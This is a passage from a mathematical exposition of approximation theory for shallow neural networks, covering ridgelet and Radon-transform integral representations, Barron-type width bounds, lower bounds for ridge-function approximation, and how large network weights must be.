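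The density in this formula does not decay in b, because |e^(ib)| = 1, so its total weight is infinite. This doesn't matter on a compact set, because a bump centred far away contributes almost nothing there. Funahashi first replaced f by a smooth function that vanishes outside a ball, then cut off large values of w and b and replaced the remaining integral with a sum over a grid. *Elementary proof of Funahashi's theorem*, a modern version by Izuki, Noi and colleagues, uses n values for each coordinate of w and m thresholds, for a total of 2mn^d sigmoid units. For the ReLU, we can take ψ to be the triangular hat ReLU(t + 1) − 2ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1), for which ψ̂(1) is about 0.92.

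### The ridgelet transform

Murata, Candès and Rubin independently found a more flexible formula between 1996 and 1998. It contains a second function of one variable, ρ, which we may choose separately from the activation. The ridgelet transform of f is

R_ρ f(w, b) = ∫ f(x) ρ(w·x − b) dx.

Candès chose the name because the graph of ρ(w·x − b) has the shape of a ridge. Let w = λω, where ω has length one and λ > 0. As in the slice theorem, we can integrate over the hyperplanes ω·x = t first:

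R_ρ f(λω, b) = ∫ Rf(ω, t) ρ(λt − b) dt.

The ridgelet transform takes the Radon transform and then, for each direction, compares it with shifted and stretched copies of ρ. This second step is a one-dimensional wavelet transform.

To reconstruct f, we use R_ρ f as the density of a network with activation σ:

> ∫∫ R_ρ f(w, b) σ(w·x − b) db dw = C f(x), with C = (2π)^(d−1) ∫ σ̂(r) ρ̂(−r) |r|^(−d) dr.

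The pair (ρ, σ) is admissible if C is finite and not zero. In that case, R_ρ f/C is a density for f.

Sonoda and colleagues derive the formula in three steps, which they call the Fourier slice method. They start from a network with an unknown density γ(w, b). For fixed w, the integral over b is a convolution, so Fourier inversion turns the network into

(1/2π) ∫∫ γ̂(w, r) σ̂(r) e^(ir w·x) dr dw,

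where γ̂ is the transform of γ in b. They then substitute ξ = rw, which gives dw = |r|^(−d) dξ and removes r from the wave e^(iξ·x). Finally, they look for a density of the form γ̂(ξ/r, r) = f̂(ξ) ρ̂(−r). The double integral then splits into a product. The integral over ξ gives f(x) by Fourier inversion, and the integral over r gives C. Transforming γ̂ back shows that γ is R_ρ f.

For the classical network, the result holds in mean square for every square-integrable f. The same steps apply wherever a suitable Fourier transform exists. Sonoda and colleagues use them to find ridgelet transforms for networks over finite fields, networks on curved spaces such as hyperbolic space, and convolutional and pooling layers.

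### An admissible pair for the ReLU

Let d = 2 and σ = ReLU, and let ρ be the fourth derivative of exp(−t²/2),

ρ(t) = (t⁴ − 6t² + 3) exp(−t²/2).

Its Fourier transform is √(2π) r⁴ exp(−r²/2). Away from r = 0, the ReLU contributes −1/r² and the factor |r|^(−d) contributes 1/r², so all powers of r cancel:

C = −2π · √(2π) ∫ exp(−r²/2) dr = −4π².

The ReLU and the fourth derivative of the Gaussian form an admissible pair. If we use the second derivative, the integrand behaves like 1/r² near zero, so C is infinite. If we keep the fourth derivative but replace the ReLU with the step, the integrand is odd, so C is zero. The step forms an admissible pair with the third derivative, for which C = 4π².

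The factor |r|^(−d) requires ρ̂(r) to approach zero as r approaches 0, which makes ρ oscillate. Sonoda and Murata show that ρ acts as the filter in filtered backprojection. For the ReLU in any dimension, we can take ρ̂(r) = r^m exp(−r²/2) with any even m greater than d + 1. The logistic function is no harder to handle, because its transform is now a factor in an integral instead of a divisor.

### Unbounded activations

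The calculation used the Fourier transform of the ReLU, although the integral that normally defines it diverges. Sonoda and Murata resolve this by treating the transform as a distribution, which is defined by its integrals against Schwartz functions and need not have a value at each point. Every activation that grows at most polynomially has a Fourier transform in this sense. The ReLU's transform equals −1/r² for r ≠ 0 and has another term concentrated at r = 0, which comes from the linear part t/2 of ReLU(t) = |t|/2 + t/2.

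Sonoda and Murata leave out the point r = 0 when they define C. The transform of a polynomial is concentrated at that point, so C = 0 for a polynomial activation with any ρ, and adding a polynomial to σ does not change C. They therefore treat two activations that differ by a polynomial as the same object, known as a Lizorkin distribution. The added polynomial also does not change the network's output if ρ has enough vanishing moments, meaning that ∫ ρ(t) t^j dt = 0 for every j up to the polynomial's degree. The ρ in the example has this property for j ≤ 3.

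The theorem assumes that f and f̂ are integrable, that ρ is a Schwartz function and that the pair (σ, ρ) is admissible. The reconstruction formula then holds at every point where f is continuous, if we take the integral over the lengths of w as a limit. This result agrees with Leshno and colleagues' condition that σ must not be a polynomial.

Sonoda and Murata also tested the formula numerically by trying to reconstruct sin(2πx) on [−1, 1] as a sum of units on a grid of about 360,000 pairs (w, b). With the ReLU and the step, admissible choices of ρ reproduced the curve. The linear activation failed, as the theory predicts. When they paired the ReLU with a ρ for which C is infinite, the reconstructed curve lacked sharpness, which they attribute to the pair acting as a low-pass filter.

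### Many densities for one function

Every admissible ρ gives a density R_ρ f/C that represents the same function f. The difference between two such densities defines an infinitely wide network that outputs zero everywhere.

For the ReLU, we can see where this freedom comes from. Because

ReLU(λω·x − b) = λ ReLU(ω·x − b/λ) for λ > 0,

we can rescale every unit so that its inner weight vector has length one, and then combine the units that have the same direction and threshold. By the slice theorem, the combined density has the Fourier transform |r|^(d+1) f̂(rω) in t, times a constant that depends on ρ if ρ is symmetric. Dividing by C cancels this constant. Every symmetric ρ therefore leads back to the density k that we found by integrating by parts, and the choice of ρ only determines how the weight is spread over inner weights of different lengths.

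As with step units, f does not determine the density k uniquely, even when all inner weights have length one. Adding to k a function that takes opposite values at (ω, t) and (−ω, −t) changes the network only by an affine function. A measure of how much weight f requires therefore has to use the smallest total weight among all densities for f.

### Polynomials

Polynomials fall outside these formulas because their integrals over hyperplanes diverge. Lee (2026), in *Explicit integral representations and quantitative bounds for two-layer ReLU networks*, represents every polynomial exactly, on all of R^d, without using the Radon transform. Let f_k be the part of f of degree k. In f_k, replace each power x_i^n with the Hermite polynomial of degree n in v_i (v_i² becomes v_i² − 1, for example, and v_i³ becomes v_i³ − 3v_i), and call the result F_k(v). If v is a random vector whose coordinates are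 independent standard Gaussians, then

f(x) = f(0) + ∇f(0)·x + 2 E ∫_0^∞ [Σ_{k≥2} s^(k−2) F_k(v)/(k − 2)!] ReLU(v·x − s) ds,

where E is the average over v.

For f(x) = x_1x_2, this becomes

x_1x_2 = 2 E[v_1v_2 ∫_0^∞ ReLU(v·x − s) ds].

The inner integral is (v·x)²/2 when v·x > 0 and zero otherwise. Since v and −v are equally likely, the right side equals ½ E[v_1v_2(v·x)²]. Only the cross term 2v_1v_2x_1x_2 of the square contributes to the average, so the right side equals x_1x_2. A unit has a positive output weight when v_1 and v_2 have the same sign, and a negative one otherwise.

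With one input, Lee's examples show the non-uniqueness directly. If v is Gaussian, we can represent x² by giving the unit ReLU(vx − s) the output weight 2(v² − 1), which is negative for |v| < 1, or the output weight 4v²/3, which is never negative. We can also use only the inner weights 1 and −1:

x² = 2 ∫_0^∞ [ReLU(x − s) + ReLU(−x − s)] ds.

(Lee's printed version of this formula is too large by a factor of 2.) Rescaling the inner weights to 1 or −1 turns both Gaussian versions into this formula. A trained network looked most like the version with negative weights, although Lee notes that the network's initial weights might explain the resemblance.

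To obtain a finite network, Lee draws N units at random. For input distributions with mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, he bounds the root-mean-square error by a constant divided by √N. The constant depends on the polynomial's coefficients, the spread of the inputs and the dimension. For inputs in the unit ball, its dependence on the dimension stays bounded.

### Inputs with infinitely many coordinates

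In some applications the input is a function, such as the initial state of a differential equation, and the network must approximate the map from this function to the solution. The ridgelet formula does not carry over directly, because infinite-dimensional space has no useful counterpart of ordinary volume dw, and the factor |r|^(−d) has no meaning when d is infinite.

In *Constructive Universal Approximation by Infinite-Dimensional Neural Networks via Gaussian-Weighted Ridgelet Transform* (2026), Sonoda, Galimberti and colleagues replace volume with a mixture of Gaussian distributions of all sizes. They choose the mixture so that the substitution ξ = rw produces a factor |r|^(−α), where α can be any positive number. The admissibility condition then keeps its form, with α in place of d. Since the Gaussian weights distort the reconstruction, the formula also needs an invertible correction.

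This constructively proves universal approximation on compact sets of such inputs for every continuous, non-polynomial activation that grows at most polynomially. The proof also covers networks whose outputs are functions. The error on a compact set is at most a constant divided by √N if the activation has bounded slope, as the ReLU does, and the target's density has finite total weight and finite second moments. The researchers checked their theorems in the proof assistant Lean, but checked two clauses only in a slightly weaker form.

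The density is explicit when the target is given as a Fourier integral. The proof first approximates any other continuous target by a Fourier integral, and the constant in the error bound depends on which approximation is used. The theorem therefore gives no single relation between width and precision that holds for all continuous targets.

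## How many hidden units does a given precision need?

Ito's partition turns an integral representation into a finite network, but it doesn't specify how many units the network has. If we draw the units at random instead, we can find the number with elementary statistics.

### Drawing the units at random

Suppose that f(x) = ∫∫ g(ω, t) H(ω·x − t) dt dω, and let A = ∫∫ |g| dt dω be the total weight. Draw a pair (ω, t) with probability density |g|/A, and define the random function

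X(x) = A · sign(g(ω, t)) · H(ω·x − t).

Its expected value at x is f(x), because the factor A and the sign restore g inside the integral. The average of N independent draws is a two-layer network of width N, with output weights A/N or −A/N. Its expected value at x is also f(x), and its variance is 1/N times the variance of X(x). Since X(x)² ≤ A², this is at most (A² − f(x)²)/N. We can average over x with any probability distribution on the inputs, which gives

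> expected mean squared error ≤ A²/N.

At least one draw does no worse than the average, so a network with this error exists.

For the three-dimensional Gaussian, A is about 3.79. The bound guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.1 with about 1,430 units and 0.01 with about 143,000. We can divide both numbers by four by subtracting ½ from every step, which leaves f unchanged because the density g integrates to zero. Then X(x)² equals A²/4 at every x, and about 360 units plus a constant term are enough for an error of 0.1. Reducing the error tenfold still takes a hundred times as many units. The dimension affects this count only through A.

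Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, credits the sampling argument to Maurey. Lee Jones found a version that adds one unit at a time, and Kainen, Kůrková and Sanguineti (2013), in *Approximating Multivariable Functions by Feedforward Neural Nets*, give a short proof of it. Suppose that f_n is an average of n scaled units and that its mean squared error e_n² is at most A²/n. Adding a scaled unit X gives f_(n+1) = (n f_n + X)/(n + 1), with error

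f − f_(n+1) = [n(f − f_n) + (f − X)]/(n + 1).

Now square this and average over the random choice of X. The cross term vanishes because f − X has mean zero, and the mean square of f − X is at most A². Some X therefore gives

e_(n+1)² ≤ (n² e_n² + A²)/(n + 1)² ≤ A²/(n + 1).

So we can find a good network by searching for one unit at a time, although Barron notes that the error as a function of a single unit's parameters can still have many local minima.

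A small error bound can be uninformative if f itself is small, because the zero function may do as well. The zero function's mean squared error is the mean of f², and the bound is smaller than this only if N + 1 exceeds A² divided by that mean. For inputs distributed uniformly over the unit ball in three dimensions, 25 units are enough to bring the bound below the zero function's error when f is the Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2). The narrower Gaussian exp(−100|x|²/2) has the same total weight but requires about 10,800 units.

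### The sampling distribution

We could draw the units from a different density π and correct for it by giving each unit the weight g/π. The mean is still f, but the error bound now contains ∫∫ g²/π instead of A². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this integral is smallest when π is proportional to |g|.

A poor choice of sampling distribution can make the bound infinite. Welper (2026), in *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks*, considers ReLU units on [0,1] and the function |x − ½|^α, with α between 1 and 1.5. With one input, the density is the function's second derivative, which is proportional to |x − ½|^(α−2). Its absolute value has a finite integral, but its square does not. If we draw the thresholds uniformly, the variance is therefore infinite, and the sampling argument gives no rate. Drawing most of them near ½ restores the rate N^(−1/2).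 The best sampling distribution also includes a factor for the unit's root-mean-square size, since a unit that is active on only a small part of the interval contributes less to the error.

### Barron's theorem

To use the sampling bound, we need to know the total weight. Barron estimates it from the Fourier transform. Write f(x) = ∫ F(w) e^(iw·x) dw, so that F = f̂/(2π)^d, and define

C_f = ∫ |w| |F(w)| dw.

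This constant adds up the frequencies in f, each multiplied by its amplitude. Barron's theorem says:

> For every sigmoid σ, every probability distribution on the ball of radius r, and every N, some network of width N has mean squared error at most (2rC_f)²/N.

The proof converts waves into steps. Let θ(w) be the phase of F(w). Since f is real,

f(x) − f(0) = ∫ |F(w)| [cos(w·x + θ(w)) − cos θ(w)] dw.

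On the ball, w·x runs from −r|w| to r|w|. The cosine has slope at most 1, so its rises and falls over this range add up to at most 2r|w|. A staircase can therefore approximate this wave with output weights whose absolute values sum to at most 2r|w|. Multiplying by |F(w)| and integrating over w gives a total weight of at most 2rC_f, and the sampling argument then gives the error bound. Steep sigmoids can replace the steps because the theorem bounds the mean squared error.

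For the Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2), F is a Gaussian probability density, so C_f is the average length of a Gaussian vector, which is at most √d. In three dimensions it is about 1.60. On the unit ball, Barron's total weight is then 3.19, compared with 3.79 for Ito's density, but Barron's grows in proportion to the ball's radius. It also grows if we make the Gaussian narrower, whereas Ito's does not.

The theorem also covers inputs with infinitely many coordinates. Barron gives an example in which each input is a function on [0,1], the target is the characteristic function of a Gaussian process, and C_f ≤ 1. If the inputs lie in the unit ball, 400 units are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

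### Exponential growth inside the constant

The rate N^(−1/2) is the same for every d, but C_f is an integral over d-dimensional space and may grow exponentially with d. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, says that C_f grows exponentially for many radial functions and many products of one-variable functions.

We can calculate the constant for a smooth version of parity. Let

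f(x) = product over j of √e · x_j · exp(−x_j²/2).

The function's largest absolute value is 1, which it reaches at the corners of the cube with coordinates ±1. Its sign there shows whether the number of negative coordinates is even or odd. The integral of |F| is √(2e/π), or about 1.32, for each factor, and so about 1.32^d for the whole product. C_f is about 5.3 for d = 3 and about 29,000 for d = 30. For d = 30, a ball that contains the corners has radius √30, and Barron's theorem gives about 10^13 units for an error of 0.1.

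This is only an upper bound, so a large total weight makes the guarantee weak but doesn't prove that a small network must fail. For example, if the inputs are just the corners, 30 step units reproduce f exactly. The sum x_1 + … + x_30 takes 31 values on the corners, and the parity alternates from each value to the next, so a staircase in this one direction is enough. In their survey, Kainen and colleagues make the same point about functions whose total weight grows exponentially.

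The survey also objects to calling these rates "dimension-independent", because requiring the total weight to be at most 1 excludes more and more functions as d grows. Barron shows that C_f can be made finite on every ball if f has ⌊d/2⌋ + 2 continuous derivatives, which is 7 derivatives for d = 10 and 52 for d = 100.

### Units chosen before the target

Barron's sampling distribution depends on f, and he proves that the rate requires this dependence. Suppose we fix n functions in advance, such as hidden units with fixed inner weights and thresholds, and adjust only the output weights. Then for some f with C_f ≤ C, the root-mean-square error on the unit cube is at least a constant times (C/d) n^(−1/d).

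The proof uses 2n orthonormal functions, meaning that each has mean square 1 and the product of any two has mean zero. If we project them onto the span of the n fixed units, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most n. At least one projection therefore has squared length at most ½, so the corresponding function lies at a squared distance of at least ½ from every linear combination of the fixed units.

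Barron uses waves in the cube as the orthonormal functions. The number of waves with frequency up to m grows like m^d, so we can find 2n of them with frequencies of order n^(1/d). To keep C_f ≤ C, we must divide each wave by its frequency, which leaves an amplitude of order n^(−1/d).

With ten inputs, tenfold precision therefore requires 10^10 times as many fixed units, but at most 100 times as many if we choose the units to suit f. The number of fixed units needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Adapting the inner weights avoids this problem for functions with bounded C_f.

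### Functions invisible to a finite set of directions

The Radon transform gives a more direct reason why a fixed set of directions cannot be enough. Suppose that d ≥ 2 and that every unit must use one of the directions ω_1, …, ω_n, with no limit on the number of units. For each j, choose a non-zero vector v_j perpendicular to ω_j. Let φ be a smooth bump that vanishes outside the unit ball, and define

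ψ = (v_1·∇)(v_2·∇) … (v_n·∇) φ.

Each operator v_j·∇, the derivative in direction v_j, multiplies the Fourier transform by i(v_j·ξ), which is zero on the line ξ = rω_j. By the slice theorem, Rψ(ω_j, t) = 0 for every t and j. We can also see this without Fourier transforms. The vector v_j is parallel to the hyperplanes ω_j·x = t, and the derivative in direction v_j integrates to zero over each hyperplane because the bump vanishes at both ends of every line in that direction.

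The function ψ is not zero. If a function vanishes outside a ball and its derivative in some direction is zero everywhere, it is constant along each line in that direction and hence zero. If ψ were zero, applying this n times would give φ = 0, a contradiction.

No ridge function in the allowed directions helps to approximate ψ. For any profile p,

∫ ψ(x) p(ω_j·x) dx = ∫ p(t) Rψ(ω_j, t) dt = 0.

If S is a sum of such ridge functions, the cross term in the squared error vanishes, and over the unit ball

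∫ (ψ − S)² dx = ∫ ψ² dx + ∫ S² dx.

The best choice is S = 0. In the language of Cybenko's proof, ψ is the density of an invisible measure.

Taking n derivatives makes ψ oscillate rapidly, but far fewer are enough when d is large. We can replace the product of the operators v_j·∇ by P(∇), where P is any non-zero homogeneous polynomial of degree m that vanishes at ω_1, …, ω_n. Vanishing at these points imposes n linear conditions on the coefficients of P, so a suitable P exists whenever there are more than n coefficients. With ten inputs, a homogeneous polynomial of degree 5 has 2,002 coefficients. So for any 1,000 directions, some combination of fifth derivatives of ψ is orthogonal to every ridge function in those directions.

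In general, the necessary degree m grows like n^(1/(d−1)), and a function hidden in this way varies on a scale of about 1/m. If its derivatives up to order s must stay bounded, its height can be at most about m^(−s). This suggests that approximation with n fixed directions has an error of order n^(−s/(d−1)).

The argument does not yet limit networks in general, because we can choose the directions after seeing the target. In the plane, if φ is nowhere negative, ψ has a non-zero Radon transform in every direction except the n we used to build it, so a single unit in a new direction reduces the error. To prove that the width must grow, we need functions that are hard to approximate for every choice of directions.

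### Lower bounds when the directions may depend on the target

The standard results concern Sobolev classes, which contain functions with bounded derivatives up to some order s. We can think of functions on the unit ball whose partial derivatives up to order s all have absolute value at most 1, though the theorems also cover bounds on average sizes. Maiorov (2010), in *Best approximation by ridge functions in L_p-spaces*, states that the worst error over such a class, with the best sum of n ridge functions for each target, is of order

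n^(−s/(d−1)).

The lower bound allows both the directions and the profiles of the ridge functions to depend on the target. A network of width N is a sum of N ridge functions, so the bound applies to every activation function. It also holds for weights of any size, however we find them. *On the best approximation by ridge functions in the uniform norm* (2002) had already established the same order for the uniform error. Geuchen, Salanevich and colleagues (2024) found a gap in the 2010 proof and repaired it in *On Best Approximation by Multivariate Ridge Functions*.

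Polynomial approximation gives the matching upper bound. Polynomials of degree m can approximate every function in the class with an error of order m^(−s), and any such polynomial can be written exactly as a sum of about m^(d−1) ridge functions. The directions of these ridge functions need not depend on the target, which is explicit in Geuchen and colleagues' theorem. Adapting the directions to the target therefore doesn't improve the worst-case order for Sobolev classes, whereas adapting the units improves it greatly for functions with bounded C_f.

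Nearly all functions with s derivatives have a mean-square error of the same order as the worst case. Maiorov, Meir and Ratsaby constructed a uniform probability distribution over these functions and proved that the error is of order n^(−s/(d−1)) for all of them except a set of probability at most e^(−cn^(d/(d−1))), where c is a positive constant.

The exponent s/(d − 1) applies when the units can have arbitrary profiles. For ordinary activations the error decreases more slowly, as we can see from a family of small bumps. We divide a cube inside the ball into M equal cells, with sides proportional to M^(−1/d), and put a bump in each cell, pointing up or down. The bumps can have height cM^(−s/d), for some constant c > 0, and stay within the limits on the derivatives. This gives 2^M functions, one for each pattern of signs.

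For networks whose activation is a power of the ReLU, we can count sign patterns. If the uniform error is less than the height of the bumps, the network has the same sign as the target function at the centre of every cell. But networks of width N can produce all 2^M sign patterns only if M is at most a constant times N log N. (The largest such M is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the richness of a family of functions.) If M is slightly larger than this, there is a pattern that no network of width N produces, and the error for the corresponding function is at least a constant times (N log N)^(−s/d).

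DeVore, Howard and Micchelli assumed instead that the parameters depend continuously on the target. For such a method with P parameters, take M = P + 1 bumps with heights between −cM^(−s/d) and cM^(−s/d), at least one of them at one of these limits. The possible heights form the surface of a (P + 1)-dimensional cube. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from this surface to lists of P numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. These points correspond to two functions f and −f, which therefore have the same approximation g. Since f − g and −f − g differ by 2f, at least one of the errors is no smaller than the largest value of |f|. The worst error is thus at least c(P + 1)^(−s/d), where P = N(d + 2) + 1 for a network of width N.

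This bound holds for any activation, but it makes the strong assumption that the choice of network depends continuously on the target. Suppose the target is a combination of two perpendicular units of equal size, and we may use only one of them. The best approximation uses the unit with the larger coefficient, so it jumps to the other unit when that unit's coefficient becomes larger. Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt proved that, for 1 < p < ∞, no continuous choice of network keeps the error within any fixed amount of the best possible error for all functions in L_p, the functions whose p-th power is integrable. Kainen and colleagues conclude in their survey that lower bounds based on continuity do not automatically apply to neural networks.

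### Rates for the ReLU and its powers

*Approximation Rates for Shallow ReLU^k Neural Networks on Sobolev Spaces* (Mao, Siegel and Xu, 2025) uses the Radon transform to prove upper bounds that nearly match the known lower bounds for networks with activation max(t, 0)^k. The paper first shows that a sufficiently smooth function has finite total weight.

Extend f from the unit ball to all of space. By the repeated integration by parts described earlier, the density for max(t, 0)^k is a constant times the (k + 1)-th derivative of the filtered transform h. In Fourier terms, the filter contributes |r|^(d−1) and the derivatives contribute |r|^(k+1). The integral of the squared density is therefore a constant times

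∫∫ |r|^(2(d+k)) |f̂(rω)|² dr dω = 2 ∫ |ξ|^(d+2k+1) |f̂(ξ)|² dξ.

The power on the right is smaller because dξ = r^(d−1) dr dω. A derivative of order s multiplies |f̂|² by |ξ|^(2s), so the right side measures the mean-square size of the derivatives of order

S = (d + 2k + 1)/2.

(If S is not a whole number, this formula defines the derivative of order S.) On the unit ball we need only thresholds between −1 and 1, plus a polynomial that a fixed number of extra units can supply. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a density whose square has a finite integral over this bounded set also has a finite total weight.

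Random sampling would now give an error of order N^(−1/2). Nearby units are similar to one another, so it is better to distribute them more evenly than random draws do. Earlier work that Mao and colleagues build on achieves this with tools from discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly finite sets can represent a whole. The improved rate is

N^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)) = N^(−S/d),

and it holds even for the uniform error. For the ReLU with ten inputs, the exponent is 0.65 instead of 0.5, and tenfold precision costs about 35 times as many units instead of 100. With a hundred inputs it costs about 87 times as many, so the gain almost disappears. A theorem of Makovoz, which Kainen and colleagues describe in their survey, likewise shows that for step units and many sigmoids the exponent in the sampling bound cannot exceed ½ + 1/d.

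If f has only s < S derivatives, we can smooth it over a distance δ first. This changes f by about δ^s and increases the derivatives of order S to about δ^(s−S). The total error is then of order

δ^s + δ^(s−S) N^(−S/d),

and with δ = N^(−1/d) both terms equal N^(−s/d). Together with earlier results, Mao and colleagues' theorem gives this rate for all s up to S when we measure the derivatives and the error in the same L_p norm with p ≥ 2. It matches the lower bound (N log N)^(−s/d) except for the logarithm.

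For functions that have only a bounded slope, s = 1 and the rate is N^(−1/d). With d = 10, reducing the error tenfold takes 10^10 times as many units, so if a thousand units give an error of 0.1, we should expect to need about 10^13 for 0.01. With two bounded derivatives the factor falls to 10^5, and with five it falls to 100. The curse of dimensionality therefore remains for any fixed degree of smoothness, and avoiding it requires smoothness that increases with d. The constants in these theorems also depend on d, so we can't calculate how many units a particular function needs from the rates alone.

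ReLU networks can benefit from a surprising amount of smoothness in the target. Their output is piecewise linear, and piecewise linear approximation on a fixed grid benefits from at most two derivatives. With ten inputs, ReLU networks benefit from up to 6.5, because we can adapt the boundaries between the pieces to the target. Mao and colleagues expect rates worse than N^(−s/d) beyond S derivatives, but leave that case open. The case p < 2 is also mostly open when d > 1.

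Smooth non-polynomial activations have no such ceiling. As we saw, about m^d units can approximate any polynomial of degree m to any precision. Some polynomial of that degree is within order m^(−s) of the target, so N units achieve an error of order N^(−s/d), for every s. Geuchen and colleagues attribute this result to Mhaskar. The simple discretisation of the Radon formula had an error of order N^(−1/d) even for very smooth functions, so it uses many more units than necessary.

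### Activations that need only a fixed width

With one input, the lower bound for ridge functions disappears, since every function of one variable is itself a ridge function. A specially designed activation can then reach any precision with a fixed number of units. Leshno and colleagues' remark that one unit can be enough has a simple explanation. Make a list p_1, p_2, p_3, … of all polynomials with rational coefficients, and define

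σ(t) = p_k(t − 2k) for 2k ≤ t ≤ 2k + 1,

with straight lines in the gaps. Then σ(x + 2k) equals p_k(x) on [0,1]. Every continuous function on [0,1] is within ε of some p_k, so a single unit with the right threshold approximates it.

The threshold now has to encode all the information about f. If we divide [0,1] into 49 equal pieces and put a triangular peak or dip with sides of slope ±1 on each, we get 2^49 functions. Any two of them differ by 1/49 somewhere, so no single network is within 0.01 of both. We therefore need at least 2^49 different thresholds, and since they are 2 apart, some have an absolute value above 10^15. With 49 ordinary step units, we reached the same precision using thresholds between 0 and 1.

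The same count applies in any dimension d and to any activation σ. To approximate all 2^M functions in the family of bumps with an error ε smaller than the bumps, we need 2^M different networks. If each parameter has at most B bits, at most B(N(d + 2) + 1) bits specify a network of width N, so this number must be at least M. For fixed B, the width must therefore grow at least in proportion to ε^(−d/s) as ε decreases.

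DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2021) describe a similar trade-off for ReLU networks, especially deep ones, in *Neural network approximation*. Such networks can achieve better approximation rates per parameter than classical methods, but they are less numerically stable, which makes good parameters hard to find.

With several inputs, even an ideal activation reduces the number of units only a little. Geuchen and colleagues cite a smooth σ for which 3n units can approximate any sum of n ridge functions as closely as desired. With one input, three units are therefore enough for any precision. With d inputs, this σ reaches the rate N^(−s/(d−1)), the best possible order by Maiorov's lower bound. For functions of ten inputs with bounded slope, reducing the error tenfold takes 10^9 times as many units instead of 10^10.

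## How large must the weights be?

The bounds on width do not limit the weights, and several of the constructions need very large ones. No construction can keep the width, the inner weights and the output weights all small. A logistic unit must be steep to imitate a step. The logistic function reaches 0.99 at ln 99, or about 4.6, so a unit that stays within 0.01 of a step everywhere beyond distance 0.01 from its threshold needs an inner weight of about 460. The square built from nearly flat logistic units had small inner weights, but its output weights were in the thousands.

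### Bounded weights fail at every width

Let σ be continuous, and allow networks of any width N on the unit cube, with |w_k| ≤ W, |b_k| ≤ B and |a_1| + … + |a_N| ≤ A. The arguments w_k·x − b_k then stay within one bounded interval, on which σ is uniformly continuous. Let m(δ) be the largest change of σ between two points of that interval at most δ apart, so that m(δ) tends to zero with δ. Every network in the class satisfies

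|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ A · m(W|x − y|).

The right-hand side doesn't contain N. The function cos(nπx_1) changes by 2 between points 1/n apart, so a network within ε of it must change by at least 2 − 2ε there. Hence

ε ≥ 1 − ½A · m(W/n),

which tends to 1 as n grows. For large n, the best network in the class is hardly better than the zero function, however many units it has.

If the constant c is also bounded, the networks have a common bound and a common limit on how fast they can vary. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, every sequence of them has a uniformly convergent subsequence, so the networks and their limits form a compact set. If the target f belongs to this set, networks within these bounds can approximate it to any precision. Otherwise, f lies at a positive distance from the set, and the error cannot fall below that distance, however wide the network is.

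The activation determines which of the three bounds cannot hold. The logistic function has slope at most ¼, so a network of logistic units has slope at most AW/4, whatever its biases. To approximate cos(nπx) on [0,1] within ½, the network must change by at least 1 over a distance 1/n, so AW ≥ 4n. However steep the units are, A must also be at least n, because each unit rises or falls by at most 1 in total and the network must rise or fall by at least 1 on each of n half-waves.

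For some other activations, large biases can replace large weights. With the exponential function, adding β to the bias has the same effect as multiplying the output weight by e^β. The activation built from a list of all polynomials with rational coefficients needs only one unit, with inner and output weights equal to 1, but the unit's bias can be extremely large.

### Small individual weights

The argument bounds the sum of the |a_k|, but each weight can still be made small, because we can replace a unit with output weight a by m copies with output weight a/m. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* proves that universality holds under any positive bound on the size of the individual output weights.

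With the ReLU, the inner weights and thresholds can be small too, because ReLU(λu) = λ ReLU(u) for λ > 0. For example, a unit whose inner weight, threshold and output weight are all 100 can be rewritten so that no parameter exceeds 0.1. We divide the inner weight and threshold by 1,000, multiply the output weight by 1,000 to compensate, and split the resulting 100,000 equally among a million copies of the unit. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) calls an activation "γ-parameter bounding" if its networks remain universal when no parameter exceeds γ. Rescaling and copying leave the sum of |a_k||w_k| unchanged, so this sum is the natural measure of a ReLU network's total weight.

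For many activations, a bounded set of inner weights is enough. Ismailov (2022), in *Approximation error of single hidden layer neural networks with fixed weights*, attributes this to White and Stinchcombe, who proved it for analytic, polygonal and polynomial-spline activations (polynomials themselves remain excluded). The output weights pay for the restriction. Suppose that a logistic network approximates x² on [−1,1] within ε and that its inner weights are at most h. By Taylor's theorem,

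|g(1) + g(−1) − 2g(0)| ≤ A h² max|σ″|,

and the largest value of |σ″| is about 0.096. For x² the left-hand side would be 2, so for g it is at least 2 − 4ε. With h = 0.1 and ε = 0.0011, this gives A ≥ 2,070. The second-difference formula reaches that precision with two output weights of about 1,100 (its middle unit is constant and can be absorbed into c). Its total of 2,200 is therefore close to the minimum, and growth like 1/h² is unavoidable.

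If W and A stay fixed, logistic networks can't approximate x² on [−1,1] to arbitrary precision, however many units they have. If they could, compactness would give a limit function that equals x² on [−1,1] and is analytic and bounded on the whole real line. But an analytic function that equals x² on an interval equals it everywhere, and x² is unbounded. If the inner weights may grow, a total output weight of 2 is enough for any precision, because x² falls by 1 and then rises by 1 on [−1,1].

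Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026), in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks*, show that width contributes little once the weights are bounded. They consider analytic activations and inputs close enough to the origin for the units' Taylor series to converge. Given bounds on the inner weights and on the sum of the |a_k|, a network with d inputs and any width lies within ε of one with order (log 1/ε)^d units. To build the smaller network, they keep some of the original units and recompute the output weights so that all derivatives at the origin up to order m stay the same. Matching these derivatives takes at most (d + m choose d) units, which is the number of derivatives. With two inputs and m = 10, 66 units are enough, even if the original network had a million. The remaining error shrinks geometrically as m grows.

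### The exact cost with one input

Networks can approximate some target functions to any precision without their total weight exceeding a fixed bound. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) calculates the smallest such bound for ReLU networks with one input.

They start from half the sum of the squared weights, ½ Σ(|w_k|² + a_k²), leaving out the biases. For each unit, ½(|w_k|² + a_k²) is at least |a_k||w_k|, and rescaling the unit until |w_k| = |a_k| makes the two equal. Minimising the squared weights is therefore the same as minimising the sum of the |a_k| with inner weights of length one. The representational cost of f is the smallest limit of this total weight along networks of any width that converge to f. With one input,

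> cost of f = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ).

Where f has a corner, the integral counts the size of the jump in slope.

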